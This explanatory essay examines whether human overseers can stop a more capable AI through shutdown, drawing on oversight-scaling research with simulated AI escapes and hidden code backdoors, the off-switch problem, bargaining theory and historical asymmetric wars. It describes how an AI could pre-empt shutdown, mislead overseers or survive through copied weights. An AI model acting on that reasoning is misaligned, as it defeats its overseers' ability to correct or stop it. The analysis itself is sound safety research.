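# Whether weaker overseers can stop a more capable AI by ending the game

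## What it means to end the game instead of playing it

A person who plays chess against a good modern program will lose every game. But the same person can unplug the computer. That takes no skill at chess, and no move by the program can prevent it.

Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, have argued for decades about how far this picture applies. The people responsible for an AI system may be less capable than the system, perhaps so much less that they cannot follow what it is doing, but they might still be able to cut its electricity, disable its chips, or take it out of use. Optimists think this is most of what overseers need, because being outplayed matters little if they can always end the game. Pessimists reply that a system capable enough to need stopping is also capable enough to anticipate being shut down.

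### The odds of playing on

Chess is a convenient place to start because it comes with numbers. Players carry Elo ratings, named after the physics professor Arpad Elo, who devised the system, and the gap between two ratings predicts how a game will go. With a win worth one point and a draw worth half, the weaker player can expect this much per game:

$$\text{expected score}=\frac{1}{1+10^{\,\text{gap}/400}}$$

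The formula gives equally rated players an expected score of half a point each. At a gap of 400 points, the weaker player's expected score is 1/11, or about 9%. At 800 it is 1/101, or about 1%, and every further 400 points divides it by roughly ten again, though it never reaches zero.

The best chess program is rated a little over 800 Elo points above the best human. ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026) puts Magnus Carlsen first in the world in December 2026, with a rating of 2804. Stockfish, a free program that runs on ordinary computers, has an estimated rating of 3650. At that gap, Carlsen's expected score is about 0.8%, or one point (a win or two draws) in 130 games. This is a rough estimate, because Elo ratings are strictly comparable only within one pool of players, and Carlsen earned his against people while Stockfish earned its against other programs. For a club player rated 1500, the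 formula gives about one point in 240,000 games, but this extrapolates so far that the exact figure means very little.

Getting better at chess barely helps. If Carlsen gained 200 points, putting him more than 100 points above the highest rating any human has ever held, his expected score would rise to about 2.4%. A head start helps more but may still not be enough. According to *Generalisation isn't actually that important*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, a program called Komodo beat the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura in 2020 while playing two pawns down. With training or a handicap, the result still depends on who plays better chess, whereas unplugging the computer is equally easy however large the rating gap is.

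Some researchers model the supervision of AI as just this sort of unequal contest. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, set a weaker "Guard" against a stronger "Houdini" whose aim is to slip out of the Guard's control, and they use the same Elo formula to predict who wins. They had language models play both roles in four games:

- Mafia, where five villagers try to identify one secret killer among them.
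- Debate, where a judge reads an argument between two debaters and has to pick the correct side.
- Backdoor Code, where Houdini hides a malicious flaw in a program and the Guard inspects it.
- Wargames, where an AI at a fictional company tries to escape over five simulated months while a monitor tries to hold it, and a third model narrates what happens.

In a chain of supervision, a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted checker of the next, and every check has to succeed. With 400 points of general ability between the first Guard and the final Houdini, the calculated success rate for the whole chain is 9.4% in Wargames, 10.0% in Backdoor Code, 13.5% in Mafia and 51.7% in Debate. The rates fall further as the supervised system gets stronger.

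These are parlour games between language models, and Engels and colleagues point out that role-playing an escape is far from escaping. The differences between the games are more informative than the individual percentages. In both Debate and Wargames, more capable Guards did better, while more capable Houdinis did little or no better. Yet Debate has the highest success rate and Wargames the lowest, because the results also depend on which side a game favours to begin with. The paper therefore recommends supervision that favours the Guard from the start and in which extra ability helps the Guard a lot and Houdini very little.

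The extreme case in their model is "task saturation", where more intelligence past some point yields no improvement. Tic-tac-toe is an example, and so is a counting game they used as a test, in which two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total and whoever says 21 wins. The first player can always win by saying 1 and then bringing the total to 6, 11, 16 and 21. A child who goes first and knows this strategy can beat any opponent, however intelligent. An overseer wants an off switch to work like this game, with the overseer moving first.

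### Exits, and what each one needs

An *overseer* is a person or institution responsible for an AI system and meant to be able to stop it, such as an engineer on shift, a company's board or a regulator. An *exit move* is an action that ends the interaction instead of competing within it. An exit move is *decisive* if it settles the outcome whatever the other side does afterwards. Unplugging a computer during a chess game is an exit move. It is decisive against a desktop, but a laptop can keep playing on its battery.

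*Pre-emption* means acting first to stop the other side from using its exit move. If someone locks the room containing the socket before the game begins, pulling the plug would still end the game, but the player can't reach it. Exit moves exist to prevent *loss of control*, a situation in which human oversight no longer constrains an AI system.

There are three main ways to end the game with today's AI. An overseer can cut the power to the building where the system runs, or leave the power on and disable the specialised chips that do the computing. The company that offers the model can also withdraw it from deployment, which means it stops running the model for users but keeps using the same machines for other work. Cutting the power is the least selective option because it stops everything else in the building too. Withdrawing the model is far more selective, but it relies on software and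 staff following instructions.

Whichever exit an overseer picks, the same four steps have to succeed:

1. Notice that something is wrong.
2. Decide to stop the system.
3. Carry the decision out.
4. Keep the system stopped.

The chess player hardly registers these as steps. Losing is obvious, nobody else has to agree, the plug is within reach, and a chess computer does not plug itself back in. For an AI system that many people depend on, each one can be hard, and the difficulties multiply. If each step succeeds with some probability, given that the ones before it did, then

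$$P(\text{exit works}) = p_{\text{notice}}\times p_{\text{decide}}\times p_{\text{carry out}}\times p_{\text{keep stopped}}$$

If each of the four steps has a 90% chance of working, the exit has about a 66% chance. If three are certain to work and the fourth has a 10% chance, the exit also has a 10% chance. If any step is certain to fail, the exit will not work, however good the hardware behind the other three. This puts the overseer at a disadvantage, because the overseer needs all four steps to work, while anyone or anything trying to defeat the exit can target the weakest.

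The game of Mafia shows how an exit can fail at the noticing step. Each day the villagers can vote a player out, and because there is only one killer, voting out the right person wins the game immediately. The killer can do nothing afterwards to undo it. Yet in the calculation by Engels and colleagues, the villagers' side still fails more than 86% of the time at a gap of 400 points, because the villagers don't know who the killer is.

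Keeping a system stopped is the step people most easily forget, because older machines stayed off once someone switched them off. A trained AI model consists of its *weights*, stored numbers that anyone with suitable hardware can use to run it, and people can copy them like any other file. Unplugging one computer that runs the chess program Stockfish, for example, leaves copies on a great many phones. Those copies are harmless because Stockfish has no goal beyond the next move. If a system's continued operation were itself the danger, one surviving copy in the wrong place could make the first three steps useless.

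### Turing, Wiener and the off switch

The idea of controlling machines by cutting their power is nearly as old as the electronic computer. In a short radio talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?* (1951), Alan Turing mostly argued that a digital computer could in principle imitate a brain. The Turing archive at King's College, Cambridge lists the talk as broadcast on the BBC Third Programme on 15 May 1951. Near the end, Turing considered why people dislike the idea of a thinking machine. It might think better than its makers, "and then where should we be?" He expected the human species to feel greatly humbled even if people could keep such machines subservient, for instance by "turning off the power at strategic moments".

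Later writers often quote Turing's phrase about turning off the power at "strategic moments", but Turing did not claim that the method would work. The phrase is part of an "even if" clause, a concession on the way to a point about human pride. Turing also thought the danger "remote but not astronomically remote", expecting it within the next thousand years if it came at all. Still, the wording shows that the difficulty would be in recognising the strategic moments. Since the phrase is plural, Turing seems to have had in mind a machine that its owners switch off now and then to keep it under control, which assumes that they succeed every time.

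Nine years later, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) directly attacked that assumption, disputing the popular belief that a man-made machine must always remain open to human interference. Machines already worked much faster than people over a limited range of tasks, he argued, so people might not understand what a machine was doing until long after it had done it. By the time a driver reacts and brakes, Wiener wrote, the car may already have hit the wall. With a machine that handles its data faster than its owners can follow, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off."

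Wiener said explicitly that this does not require a machine more intelligent than people, because speed is enough. One of the article's examples is hardly fast. A bottle factory set to produce as much as possible bankrupts its owner with unsaleable stock before the owner learns that production should have stopped six months earlier. The switch works throughout, but nobody has a reason to use it until it is too late.

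Wiener also distinguished two ways of being unable to act. A paralysed patient cannot move, while a patient with locomotor ataxia has sound muscles but falls over because he gets no signals from them about the position of his body. An overseer with a working switch but no information is like the second patient. Wiener's other example is the sorcerer's apprentice, who sets a broom to carry water and cannot make it stop. The boy sees the flood and wants it to end, but he does not know the words to stop the broom, and might drown before he found them in his master's books. More monitoring would not have helped him, because he had already decided to stop the broom and could not carry out that decision.

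For both men the machine is passive about its own switch. Turing's machines get turned off; Wiener's run on because people are slow. A sharper worry appears in Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *The Off-Switch Game*, who quote Turing's remark and then ask how hard it would be to act on. A system pursuing almost any goal will fail at it if someone switches the system off, they point out, so it has a reason to interfere with the switch, whether or not anybody gave it an instinct to survive. Switching off an advanced AI system, they conclude, "may be no easier than, say, beating AlphaGo at Go". AlphaGo was the program that had by then beaten the world's leading players of that game. (The rest of their paper works out, in a small formal model, when a machine would choose to leave its switch alone.)

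If that is right, the chess player could escape by unplugging the machine only because the plug was outside the game of chess. Once the machine can act on the plug, or on the person reaching for it, unplugging becomes part of a larger game. The Elo formula applies again in that game, with the overseer as the weaker player. Pre-empting the shutdown is then one of the machine's available moves, and there is a separate argument that a capable agent would want to make it early.

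The comparison deserves some suspicion, though. It is one sentence in an introduction, offered without evidence, and AlphaGo itself was easy to switch off because its skill at Go gave it no control over its power supply. To resist, a system would need both a motive and a way to act on at least one of the four steps. The overseers' chances therefore depend on the gap in the abilities that bear on the exit, which may be much larger or much smaller than the gap in general intelligence. *Generalisation isn't actually that important* points out that Stockfish beats people even though they understand some chess positions better than it does, so an AI system could likewise win a struggle for control without being better than people at everything. But Stockfish, though rated 850 points above the world's best player, can't prevent anyone from unplugging the computer it runs on.

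Some of the four steps probably hold up better than others as the gap in capability grows. Noticing and deciding both depend on human judgement, and a more capable system might mislead or persuade the people involved. Cutting a cable looks more like the counting game, since past a certain point extra intelligence doesn't help a system whose processor has no electricity, provided somebody reaches the cable. Keeping the system stopped depends on where its weights have been copied in the meantime. The claim that people can "just unplug it" and the claim that a superior intelligence would never let them both leave out these differences.

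## When the power to walk away or shut down gives leverage

An exit move can be useful even if nobody makes it. A tenant with a cheaper flat lined up may get a rent cut without moving, because the landlord would rather lose some rent than lose the tenant. An overseer's power to shut down an AI system might work in the same way, provided the system behaves as if it had something to lose and takes a possible shutdown into account. Threatening to shut down a chess program, for example, would not change how it plays. Bargaining theory gives fairly precise conditions for when such a power changes what the other side does, and having an off switch is not enough to meet them.

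### What happens if the talks fail

The basic model comes from *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) by the mathematician John Nash, in which two rational people can both gain by cooperating but have to agree on the terms. The *disagreement point* is what each person is left with if they never agree, and Nash set it at zero for both. He then listed conditions that a reasonable deal should meet. No other deal should be better for both people, and the two should gain equally if their positions are symmetrical. Removing deals they would not have chosen should not change the outcome. The only deal that meets all these conditions is the one with the largest product of the two people's gains.

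Suppose the two are dividing 100, and failing to agree would leave them with $d_1$ and $d_2$. If the first person gets $x$, the product of the gains is $(x-d_1)(100-x-d_2)$, which is largest at

$$x=50+\frac{d_1-d_2}{2}$$

If both people would be left with nothing without a deal, each gets 50. If the first would be left with 30 and the second with nothing, the split is 65 to 35. The first person gets more because of the better fallback, even though neither of them ends up using theirs.

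In the 1950 model neither person can affect the other without consent, which rules out threats. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) added them. *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts* (Abreu and Pearce, 2007) restates this version as a game in two stages. First each side chooses a threat, and the two threats together set the disagreement point. The 1950 model then determines the final deal from that point. If the first person can destroy 40 of the second's wealth at no cost, the disagreement point is 0 and −40, and the first person gets 70 of the 100. If carrying out the threat would also cost the first person 40, each gets 50. If it would cost 60, the threat is a mistake, because the first person ends up with 40.

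A shutdown also hurts both sides. The AI system stops getting whatever it was pursuing, and the overseer loses the service. Insofar as the two losses are comparable, threatening a shutdown that would hurt the overseer more than the system leaves the overseer in a worse bargaining position than making no threat at all.

### Threats nobody would carry out

In Nash's model, threats take effect automatically when talks fail, but real people can back down, and the other side knows it. Osborne and Rubinstein's *Models in Microeconomic Theory* (2023) gives the example of a company deciding whether to enter a market that another firm already occupies. The incumbent would prefer that the newcomer stay out, and could threaten a damaging fight. But once the newcomer is in, the incumbent does better by cooperating than fighting, so the newcomer can ignore the threat and enter.

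A threat is *credible* if its maker would gain by carrying it out when the time came. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) was mostly interested in people who lack a credible threat, and he argued that they can get one by giving up their own freedom to back down. One of his examples is a buyer who would pay up to 20,000 dollars for a house, but who makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit 5,000 if he pays more than 16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than the house is worth to him, so he would walk away, and a seller who knows about the bet has to take 16,000 or lose the sale. Schelling also pointed out that the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet.

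Schelling suggested that when a threat seems too painful to carry out, and so isn't believable, it can be broken into smaller ones. Ending a foreign aid programme may hurt the donor so much that the recipient does not believe the threat. A small cut for each small misuse of funds is easier to believe, and the first few cuts show that the donor is willing to make the rest. An overseer could similarly take away an AI system's permissions or computing time in small steps.

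### Why an exit worth 30 changes nothing

Like any other threat, a threat to walk away gives leverage only if it is credible. An *outside option* is what a party can get by leaving a negotiation, and economists had often used it as the disagreement point in Nash's formula. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An Outside Option Experiment*, called this naive. For example, two people dividing 100 would settle on 50 each if neither had anywhere else to go. If one of them then gets an outside offer of 30, the split stays at 50 each, because the other knows that nobody would leave for 30 when they could have 50 by staying. Using the offer as the disagreement point would wrongly raise that person's share to 65.

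If the outside offer is 60, leaving beats accepting 50, and the other person has to match it. The share goes up to 60 and stops there, although the formula would have given 80, because someone who already has 60 gains nothing by leaving for 60. This is the *outside option principle*. When the two sides would otherwise split the total evenly, a person with an outside option gets

$$\text{share}=\max\left(\frac{\text{total}}{2},\ \text{outside option}\right)$$

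Experiments have given the principle mixed support. Binmore and colleagues found that it predicted bargains well compared with the older method. *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options* (Kahn and Murnighan, 1993) varied outside options along with several other features, and its results largely refuted the theoretical predictions. Players without an outside option demanded more than the theory predicted, and players with one seemed to expect this.

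*Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, by Abreu and Manea, studies a seller with two possible buyers, where selling to the less keen buyer is the outside option. The principle holds if strategies ignore the history of the negotiation. If they can depend on it, the seller may get anything from half of the keener buyer's valuation to all of it. So 50 and 60 are not reliable forecasts of where real people would settle. But the option of 30 is still weak, because using it would leave its owner worse off.

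### When stopping costs more than carrying on

An overseer who threatens a shutdown is in the position of the person with the outside option. Suppose that running a system brings its overseer a benefit, that stopping it would cause some disruption on top of the lost benefit, and that running it carries a risk of serious damage. Stopping is the better choice only if

$$\text{probability of damage}\times\text{size of damage}>\text{lost benefit}+\text{disruption}$$

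If stopping the system would cost 10 million dollars in lost benefit and disruption, and the damage would be 1 billion, the overseer gains by stopping once the risk of that damage is above 1%. If customers come to rely on the system and the cost of stopping rises to 100 million, the risk has to be above 10%. At a risk of 5%, the overseer's threat to stop is therefore credible at the lower cost but not at the higher one, even though its ability to shut down the system hasn't changed.

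Whether the overseer will carry out the threat depends on its own estimate of the risk. An overseer who thinks the risk is 0.1% will not carry it out, even if the system is in fact very dangerous. The threat also gives little leverage over minor misconduct, since nobody would give up 100 million dollars to punish a system for taking a small shortcut.

In principle, the overseer could use Schelling's remedy and have a law, a contract or an automatic mechanism make the shutdown happen whether or not the overseer still wanted it. But this has the same loophole as the house buyer's bet, because the system or the customers who depend on it could try to influence whoever has the power to cancel the arrangement.

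Being predictable might even help the weaker side. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on threats involving advanced AI, relays an argument about an AI that can predict people perfectly while they cannot predict it. People could then make commitments that the AI could verify, which is a little like moving first. But the AI would also know if an overseer was going to back down. Predictability therefore helps only an overseer who has found a way to commit, and finding one is most of the difficulty.

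### Two sources of leverage over an AI

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, applies bargaining theory to the whole relationship between people and AI, and asks when people stay at least as well off as they were before AI. His model requires only that AI systems act as if they were pursuing goals and that each side's conduct affects the other, so it can apply without formal negotiations or an AI with feelings. If the two sides fail to agree, they may enter open conflict or just stop cooperating.

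The model has one unit of resources to divide. Before AI, people have all of it. AI then makes resources $s$ times as productive in human hands, with diminishing returns, so that a share $x$ gives people a payoff of

$$u_H(x)=1-e^{-sx}$$

Before AI, $s$ and $x$ are both 1, and the payoff is about 0.63. People get the same payoff later whenever $sx=1$, so they need a share of $x=1/s$. If AI makes resources five times as productive ($s=5$), a share of 0.2 leaves people as well off as before, and the AI can have the other 0.8.

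An AI with no concern for people would concede that much only if it did better by conceding than by letting the bargain fail. The model describes its position with two numbers. Its independence, $\theta$, is the fraction of its full productivity that it keeps without human labour, institutions and infrastructure. The cost of conflict, $\gamma$, is the output that people could make it lose if bargaining failed, as a fraction of what it could produce with all the resources at full productivity. Assume that the share people receive is large enough to keep the human contribution going. An AI that concedes $x$ then produces $1-x$ of that maximum, while an AI that refuses to deal is left with $\theta-\gamma$. Conceding is better for it only if

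$$x<(1-\theta)+\gamma$$

The right-hand side is people's total leverage, made up of the AI's dependence on them and the cost they can impose on it. This is the core of Mohseni's Proposition 1. With a needed share of 0.2, it works out as follows:

| AI's independence | Cost of conflict to the AI | The AI would concede anything below | Enough for people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.30 | Yes |
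| 0.9 | 0 | 0.10 | No |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.25 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | No |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Yes |

A fully independent AI gains nothing from people, so it leaves them 0.2 of its output only if it would lose more than that in a conflict. Mohseni does not count this as a mutually beneficial relationship, because the AI would do better without them.

Enough leverage makes a tolerable deal possible but doesn't guarantee one. In the model, an AI with overwhelming bargaining power leaves people with either what they would have after a conflict or what it takes to keep them working, whichever is greater. Suppose people start with a payoff of 0.63 and a conflict would reduce that by 30%, to about 0.44. They would do better to accept any offer above 0.44 than to fight, so a threat to fight for the full 0.63 would not be credible.

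Leverage also belongs to particular people rather than to humanity as a whole. If several identical groups can supply what the AI needs, they undercut one another until each gets only its disagreement payoff, however great that need is. A data centre operator who threatens to shut the AI down has little leverage if a competitor will take over the work. A coalition of all the operators has a lot, but how everyone else fares depends on how the coalition treats them.

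Mohseni assumes that both kinds of leverage fall as AI becomes more capable, and he says this is an assumption, not a result. Dependence would end once AI could do all the work people do and robots could run the supply chain for computing, although he allows that new tasks for people might keep appearing. The damage from conflict falls because the model measures it as a share of the AI's output. If people can destroy 30 units of output, they can take away 30% from an AI that produces 100, but only 10% from one that produces 300.

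That arithmetic works only if the damage people can do stays fairly fixed while the AI's output grows. With a decisive exit move, the damage grows with the output. If overseers cut the power to all the hardware an AI runs on, it loses everything it produces, whether that is 100 units or 300, so the cost of conflict stays at 1 however capable the AI becomes. The cost drops below 1 when some of the hardware is out of the overseers' reach, or when they would not go through with the shutdown. Leverage is therefore much less certain to fall if the exit moves keep up with the growth of the systems. Mohseni himself recommends preserving people's ability to impose costs, because it would be their only leverage once AI no longer depended on them.

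According to Mohseni, Matthew Barnett argued in a 2024 essay that losing leverage would not be so bad, because an AI that no longer needs humans also has less reason to harm them. Mohseni partly agrees. If an AI can get what it wants without taking anything people have, people keep what they had before AI even when bargaining fails. But an AI with open-ended goals could use the land, energy and materials that people depend on, and it could outbid them for these without violence. He compares this to the horses and mules of the United States, most of which disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. The comparison is loose, since people controlled the breeding of horses.

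Most of this disagreement is about whether an AI's goals could ever be satisfied. Mohseni accepts that if they could, and people only wanted to consume, keeping people content would take few resources and the AI would have little reason to harm them. He makes an exception for people who also want to be able to correct the AI. Correction interferes with even modest goals, so these people would still need the AI to care about them to some degree.

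### Threatening a rival's AI project

States can also use exit moves against each other's AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that in a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, a state that was falling behind would threaten to sabotage the leader's project, and the leader would hold back as a result. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The threat is supposed to be credible because waiting is so bad for the state that is behind. A leader that built a superintelligence and kept control of it could dominate everyone else, and others could not rely on its promises not to once it was that strong. If the leader lost control, everyone would be in danger. If a government believed this, sabotage would be in its interest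 even at considerable risk.

Hendrycks and colleagues also think sabotage would be fairly easy. They describe a ladder of escalation from spying to secret tampering with training runs, then open cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, and finally missile strikes and wider hostilities. Burying a data centre would make construction take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and it would not keep out hackers or disloyal staff. To keep the standoff stable, they want states to make the ladder known in advance and agree not to fortify their data centres. They also want data centres built far from cities, and inspections so that nobody attacks an ordinary consumer service by mistake.

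The objection most relevant to leverage comes from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) quote while replying to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. A state threatened with sabotage loses its project if it gives in and halts, but also if it continues and is sabotaged. Since the loss is about the same either way, the state may as well continue and hope to escape sabotage. If a lost project is worth 0 and a successful one 100, even a 10% chance of escaping sabotage gives continuing an expected value of 10, compared with 0 for halting.

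Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat of sabotage can be useful even if it doesn't stop the race. Sabotage can start small and escalate, and protecting a project against it takes money away from research. States can also tie their threats to the most dangerous methods, especially handing AI research over entirely to AI systems, which would encourage a rival to choose something safer. This improves the incentives somewhat, because a state that can keep a slower, safer project has something to lose by defying the threat. But it works only if the threatening state can tell the safer project from the dangerous one and leaves the safer one alone.

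Jason Ross Arnold doubts that states could tell whether a rival was making a bid for superintelligence. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), he points out that chips and data centres are easiest to watch, while a breakthrough may come from a better algorithm. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior US officials with R1, a model that had needed much less money and infrastructure than its American counterparts. A government could mistake a rival's stockpiling of chips for a national cloud service for a bid for superintelligence and attack, or it could miss a real bid. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months to years between fully automated AI research and superintelligence, and that inspections would give states a better view. But states would have to agree to the inspections first, and Hendrycks and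 Khoja expect this to require pressure from a deterrence regime that is already working.

They also stress that MAIM does not rely on retaliation. If the threat fails to deter, the lagging state can still disable the project, so the sabotage is itself an exit move. But that state would then have to carry out an attack on another major power. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling observed that nations have sometimes made threats sincerely and then changed their minds when the time came to act.

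## What conflicts between unequal sides show

Strong countries also change their minds in the middle of wars, and many have lost to much weaker opponents this way. France left Algeria in 1962 and the United States pulled its troops out of Vietnam in 1973, though both armies were still far stronger than the forces they were fighting. Weaker sides have got their way by different means. Some kept fighting until the stronger side gave up, some destroyed the thing the stronger side had come for, and some left. These differences make it harder to treat such wars as evidence that people could hold out against a more capable AI.

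### Outlasting a stronger army

Mack (1975), in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, started from the fact that the rebels in the colonial wars of his time could never have invaded France or the United States, so they could win only if the other side chose to stop. The war was total for the rebels because the enemy was occupying their country, while for the big country it was one expense among many, competing with welfare programmes and tax cuts. Even at the peak of the ground war in Vietnam, American troops there made up less than a quarter of one per cent of the American population, and politics rather than a lack of material resources limited how many more could be sent.

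On this account, battlefield losses matter mainly because of the quarrels they cause at home. In 1954 the Vietnamese captured the French garrison at Dien Bien Phu, which held about 3% of the French forces in Indochina, and this was enough to make the French government unwilling to continue the war. An occupying army that spreads out to hold territory also lets rebels attack its units one at a time, but if it concentrates, it leaves the rest of the country unguarded. More troops would help with both problems, but they make the war less popular.

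The war in Algeria went much as Mack describes. When the National Liberation Front (FLN) began its revolt in November 1954, France's interior minister, François Mitterrand, said that the only negotiation was war. France eventually deployed 400,000 men. In 1957 its troops broke the FLN's network in the city of Algiers, using torture widely, and the FLN never regained the military initiative. But opposition to the war grew in France, partly because of the torture and even more because of the war's growing burden on the French themselves. By 1962 President de Gaulle had granted all the rebels' original demands, with the support of most of the French public. By most historians' estimates, hundreds of thousands of Algerians had died. A weaker side can outlast a stronger one only if it can take losses on that scale and keep fighting.

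Mack argued that closed regimes, like democracies, can lose this way because their rulers also fall out over the burden of a war. Public opinion did not hinder the Soviet Union when it crushed Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, but Mack gave the example of Portugal, then a dictatorship fighting to keep its African colonies. In the spring of 1974, after he had finished the article, Portuguese officers overthrew their government, and by the end of 1975 Angola, Mozambique and Guinea-Bissau were all independent.

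### Counting the wars

Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, doubted that power makes countries indifferent. Britain fought the Boers in South Africa because it believed that its hold on India, and so its empire, depended on the sea route round the Cape. If a given gap in power always produced the same gap in resolve, strong countries should also have lost about equally often in every period. But the stronger side's share of victories fell from 88.2% in 1800–1849 to 48.8% in 1950–1999, according to Arreguín-Toft's later book, also called *How the Weak Win Wars*.

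He thought the answer lay in how the two sides' strategies combine. A direct strategy targets the enemy's armed forces, while an indirect one targets its will to fight. He counted guerrilla warfare as indirect, along with "barbarism", meaning systematic violation of the laws of war, mostly against civilians. If both sides use the same approach, the stronger side keeps its advantage and should win quickly. If the approaches differ, the war drags on, and a government that promised a quick victory comes under pressure to give up.

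To test this, Arreguín-Toft examined 197 wars fought between 1800 and 1998, mostly from the Correlates of War data, a standard catalogue of wars averaging at least 1,000 battle deaths a year. He measured each side's power by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces. He then halved the stronger side's figure to allow for its other commitments, and kept the war if the ratio was still at least five to one. The ratio for the United States and North Vietnam, with their allies, was about 53 to one. The stronger side won 76% of the wars in which both used the same approach, while the weaker side won 63% of those in which the approaches differed. Wars in which the approaches differed also lasted longer, 4.9 years on average compared with 2.7 for the others.

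The 63% figure comes from only 22 wars with opposed approaches in Arreguín-Toft's appendix, and the weaker side succeeded in 14 of them. If those wars were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 80%. The appendix also lists roughly 35 failures by the stronger side in wars where both sides used the same approach, so his theory does not predict most of the upsets he could code.

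Some of the coding is also odd. He counted stalemates and unfinished wars, including the Korean War, as defeats for the stronger side. He coded a bombing campaign as barbarism if the attacker went on killing civilians after its own damage assessments had cast serious doubt on whether the bombing worked. This makes a failing campaign more likely to be coded as an indirect attack, and under his theory an indirect attack on a conventional defence should fail. He says in a footnote that he coded Vietnam as a war of opposed approaches, but the appendix lists it as one of matching approaches, along with Algeria, French Indochina and the Soviet war in Afghanistan. Moving all four to the opposed group would strengthen his correlation. But if the best-known guerrilla victories can be coded either way, the results depend a good deal on the coder's judgement.

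The measure of power is a bigger problem when applying these results to AI. It counts only people and soldiers, so it classes Japan as the weak side in its war with China in 1894–95, and Britain and France as the weak side in the Second Opium War. Both supposedly weak sides won, in large part because they had better weapons and organisation. An AI system with no population or army would score lowest of all, so some of these "victories of the weak" are closer to warnings for human overseers than to encouragement.

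Another explanation, from *Rage Against the Machines* (2009) by Lyall and Wilson, is that the trend is due mainly to mechanisation after the First World War, which made it harder for armies to gather information from local people. If that is right, guerrillas have been winning partly because their opponents could not find them. An AI that could search phone records and camera footage at scale might not have that problem.

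### Sinking the fleet at Toulon

Destroying what the stronger side wants can work much faster than outlasting that side. After France surrendered to Germany in 1940, much of its navy was in the Mediterranean port of Toulon under the Vichy government, which collaborated with Germany but kept control of the ships. When the Allies landed in French North Africa on 8 November 1942, the Germans occupied the rest of southern France and planned to seize the fleet in a surprise attack.

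German troops reached Toulon at about four in the morning on 27 November and captured the admiral in command of the port, but his staff telephoned a warning to the arsenal. The Germans then lost time finding their way in the dark, and sentries at the main gate are said to have held them up further by asking for paperwork. Their tanks got through at about 5:25, and the flagship *Strasbourg* immediately signalled the order to scuttle. Crews opened the valves and set off explosive charges.

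The French destroyed about 77 vessels, including three battleships, seven cruisers and 15 destroyers, and 12 Frenchmen died. A handful of submarines escaped, and the Germans captured some smaller ships, most of them already damaged. In the terms used here, the scuttling was a decisive exit move, because capturing the harbour an hour later could not bring the fleet back. But France lost most of its remaining navy, and the Allies lost a fleet that might have joined them. Two weeks earlier Admiral Darlan, Vichy's former naval chief, had called on the fleet to join the Allies in North Africa, and its commander had refused.

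The French had so little time that they could hardly have sunk the ships without preparation. They had standing orders from June 1940 to do so rather than let a foreign power take them, so nobody had to decide that night whether losing the fleet was worth it. The British had not believed the French promise to sink the ships, and in July 1940 they attacked French warships at Mers-el-Kébir in Algeria to keep them from the Germans, killing nearly 1,300 sailors.

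Scuttling the fleet defeated a plan to capture it, but did not get the German army out of Toulon. Ending the game would likewise fail against an AI that could achieve its goals elsewhere.

### The plebs leave Rome

Leaving hurts the other side only if it needs the people who leave. The Roman historian Livy tells how the plebs, the ordinary citizens of Rome, walked out in 494 BC. Creditors could hold debtors in bondage, and the Senate had gone back on promises of relief to men fighting its wars. The soldiers marched to the Sacred Mount, a hill about three miles from the city, rather than attack the patricians, the ruling families. They built a camp and stayed there quietly for several days. The patricians feared what would happen if a foreign enemy attacked, so they agreed that the plebs could have their own officials, the tribunes, whom it was illegal to harm. The plebs then came home.

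How much of this happened is uncertain. Livy was writing more than 450 years later, and even the first Roman historians worked nearly 300 years after the event. Livy also mentions a version in which the plebs went to a different hill, the Aventine. In the most famous scene, the senator Menenius Agrippa wins the plebs over with a fable in which the limbs stop feeding the belly and waste away themselves. Greek writers told similar fables. Among modern historians, Tim Cornell, in *The Beginnings of Rome* (1995), is fairly willing to accept a secession of some kind, while Gary Forsythe, in *A Critical History of Early Rome* (2005), is much more sceptical. The evidence for the last secession, in about 287 BC, is stronger. After it, the decisions of the plebeian assembly became binding on all Romans.

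The story is poor evidence about 494 BC, but it shows what walking out requires. The plebs had leverage because the patricians had no other army. If the patricians could have hired one, the plebs would have lost that leverage while living on a limited supply of food. This kind of leverage is called dependence in Mohseni's model. The fable is also right that a strike hurts the strikers. People whose economy had come to rely on AI could find it hard to go without it for long.

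### Why nobody raised the bridges

The Aztec rulers of Mexico started with overwhelming local force against the Spanish but still lost. Hernán Cortés landed on the Gulf coast in April 1519 with about 500 soldiers and 16 horses. The Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, had perhaps 100,000 or more people and stood on an island in a lake, joined to the shore by causeways with removable bridges. On 8 November the ruler, Moctezuma, let Cortés in with a few hundred Spaniards and several thousand allies from Tlaxcala, a neighbouring state at war with the Aztecs.

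Cortés wrote to the king of Spain that the Aztecs could starve his men by raising the bridges, and that he had therefore hurried to build four small ships. The Aztecs had something very like an off switch, and Cortés built the ships to try to counter it before they used it.

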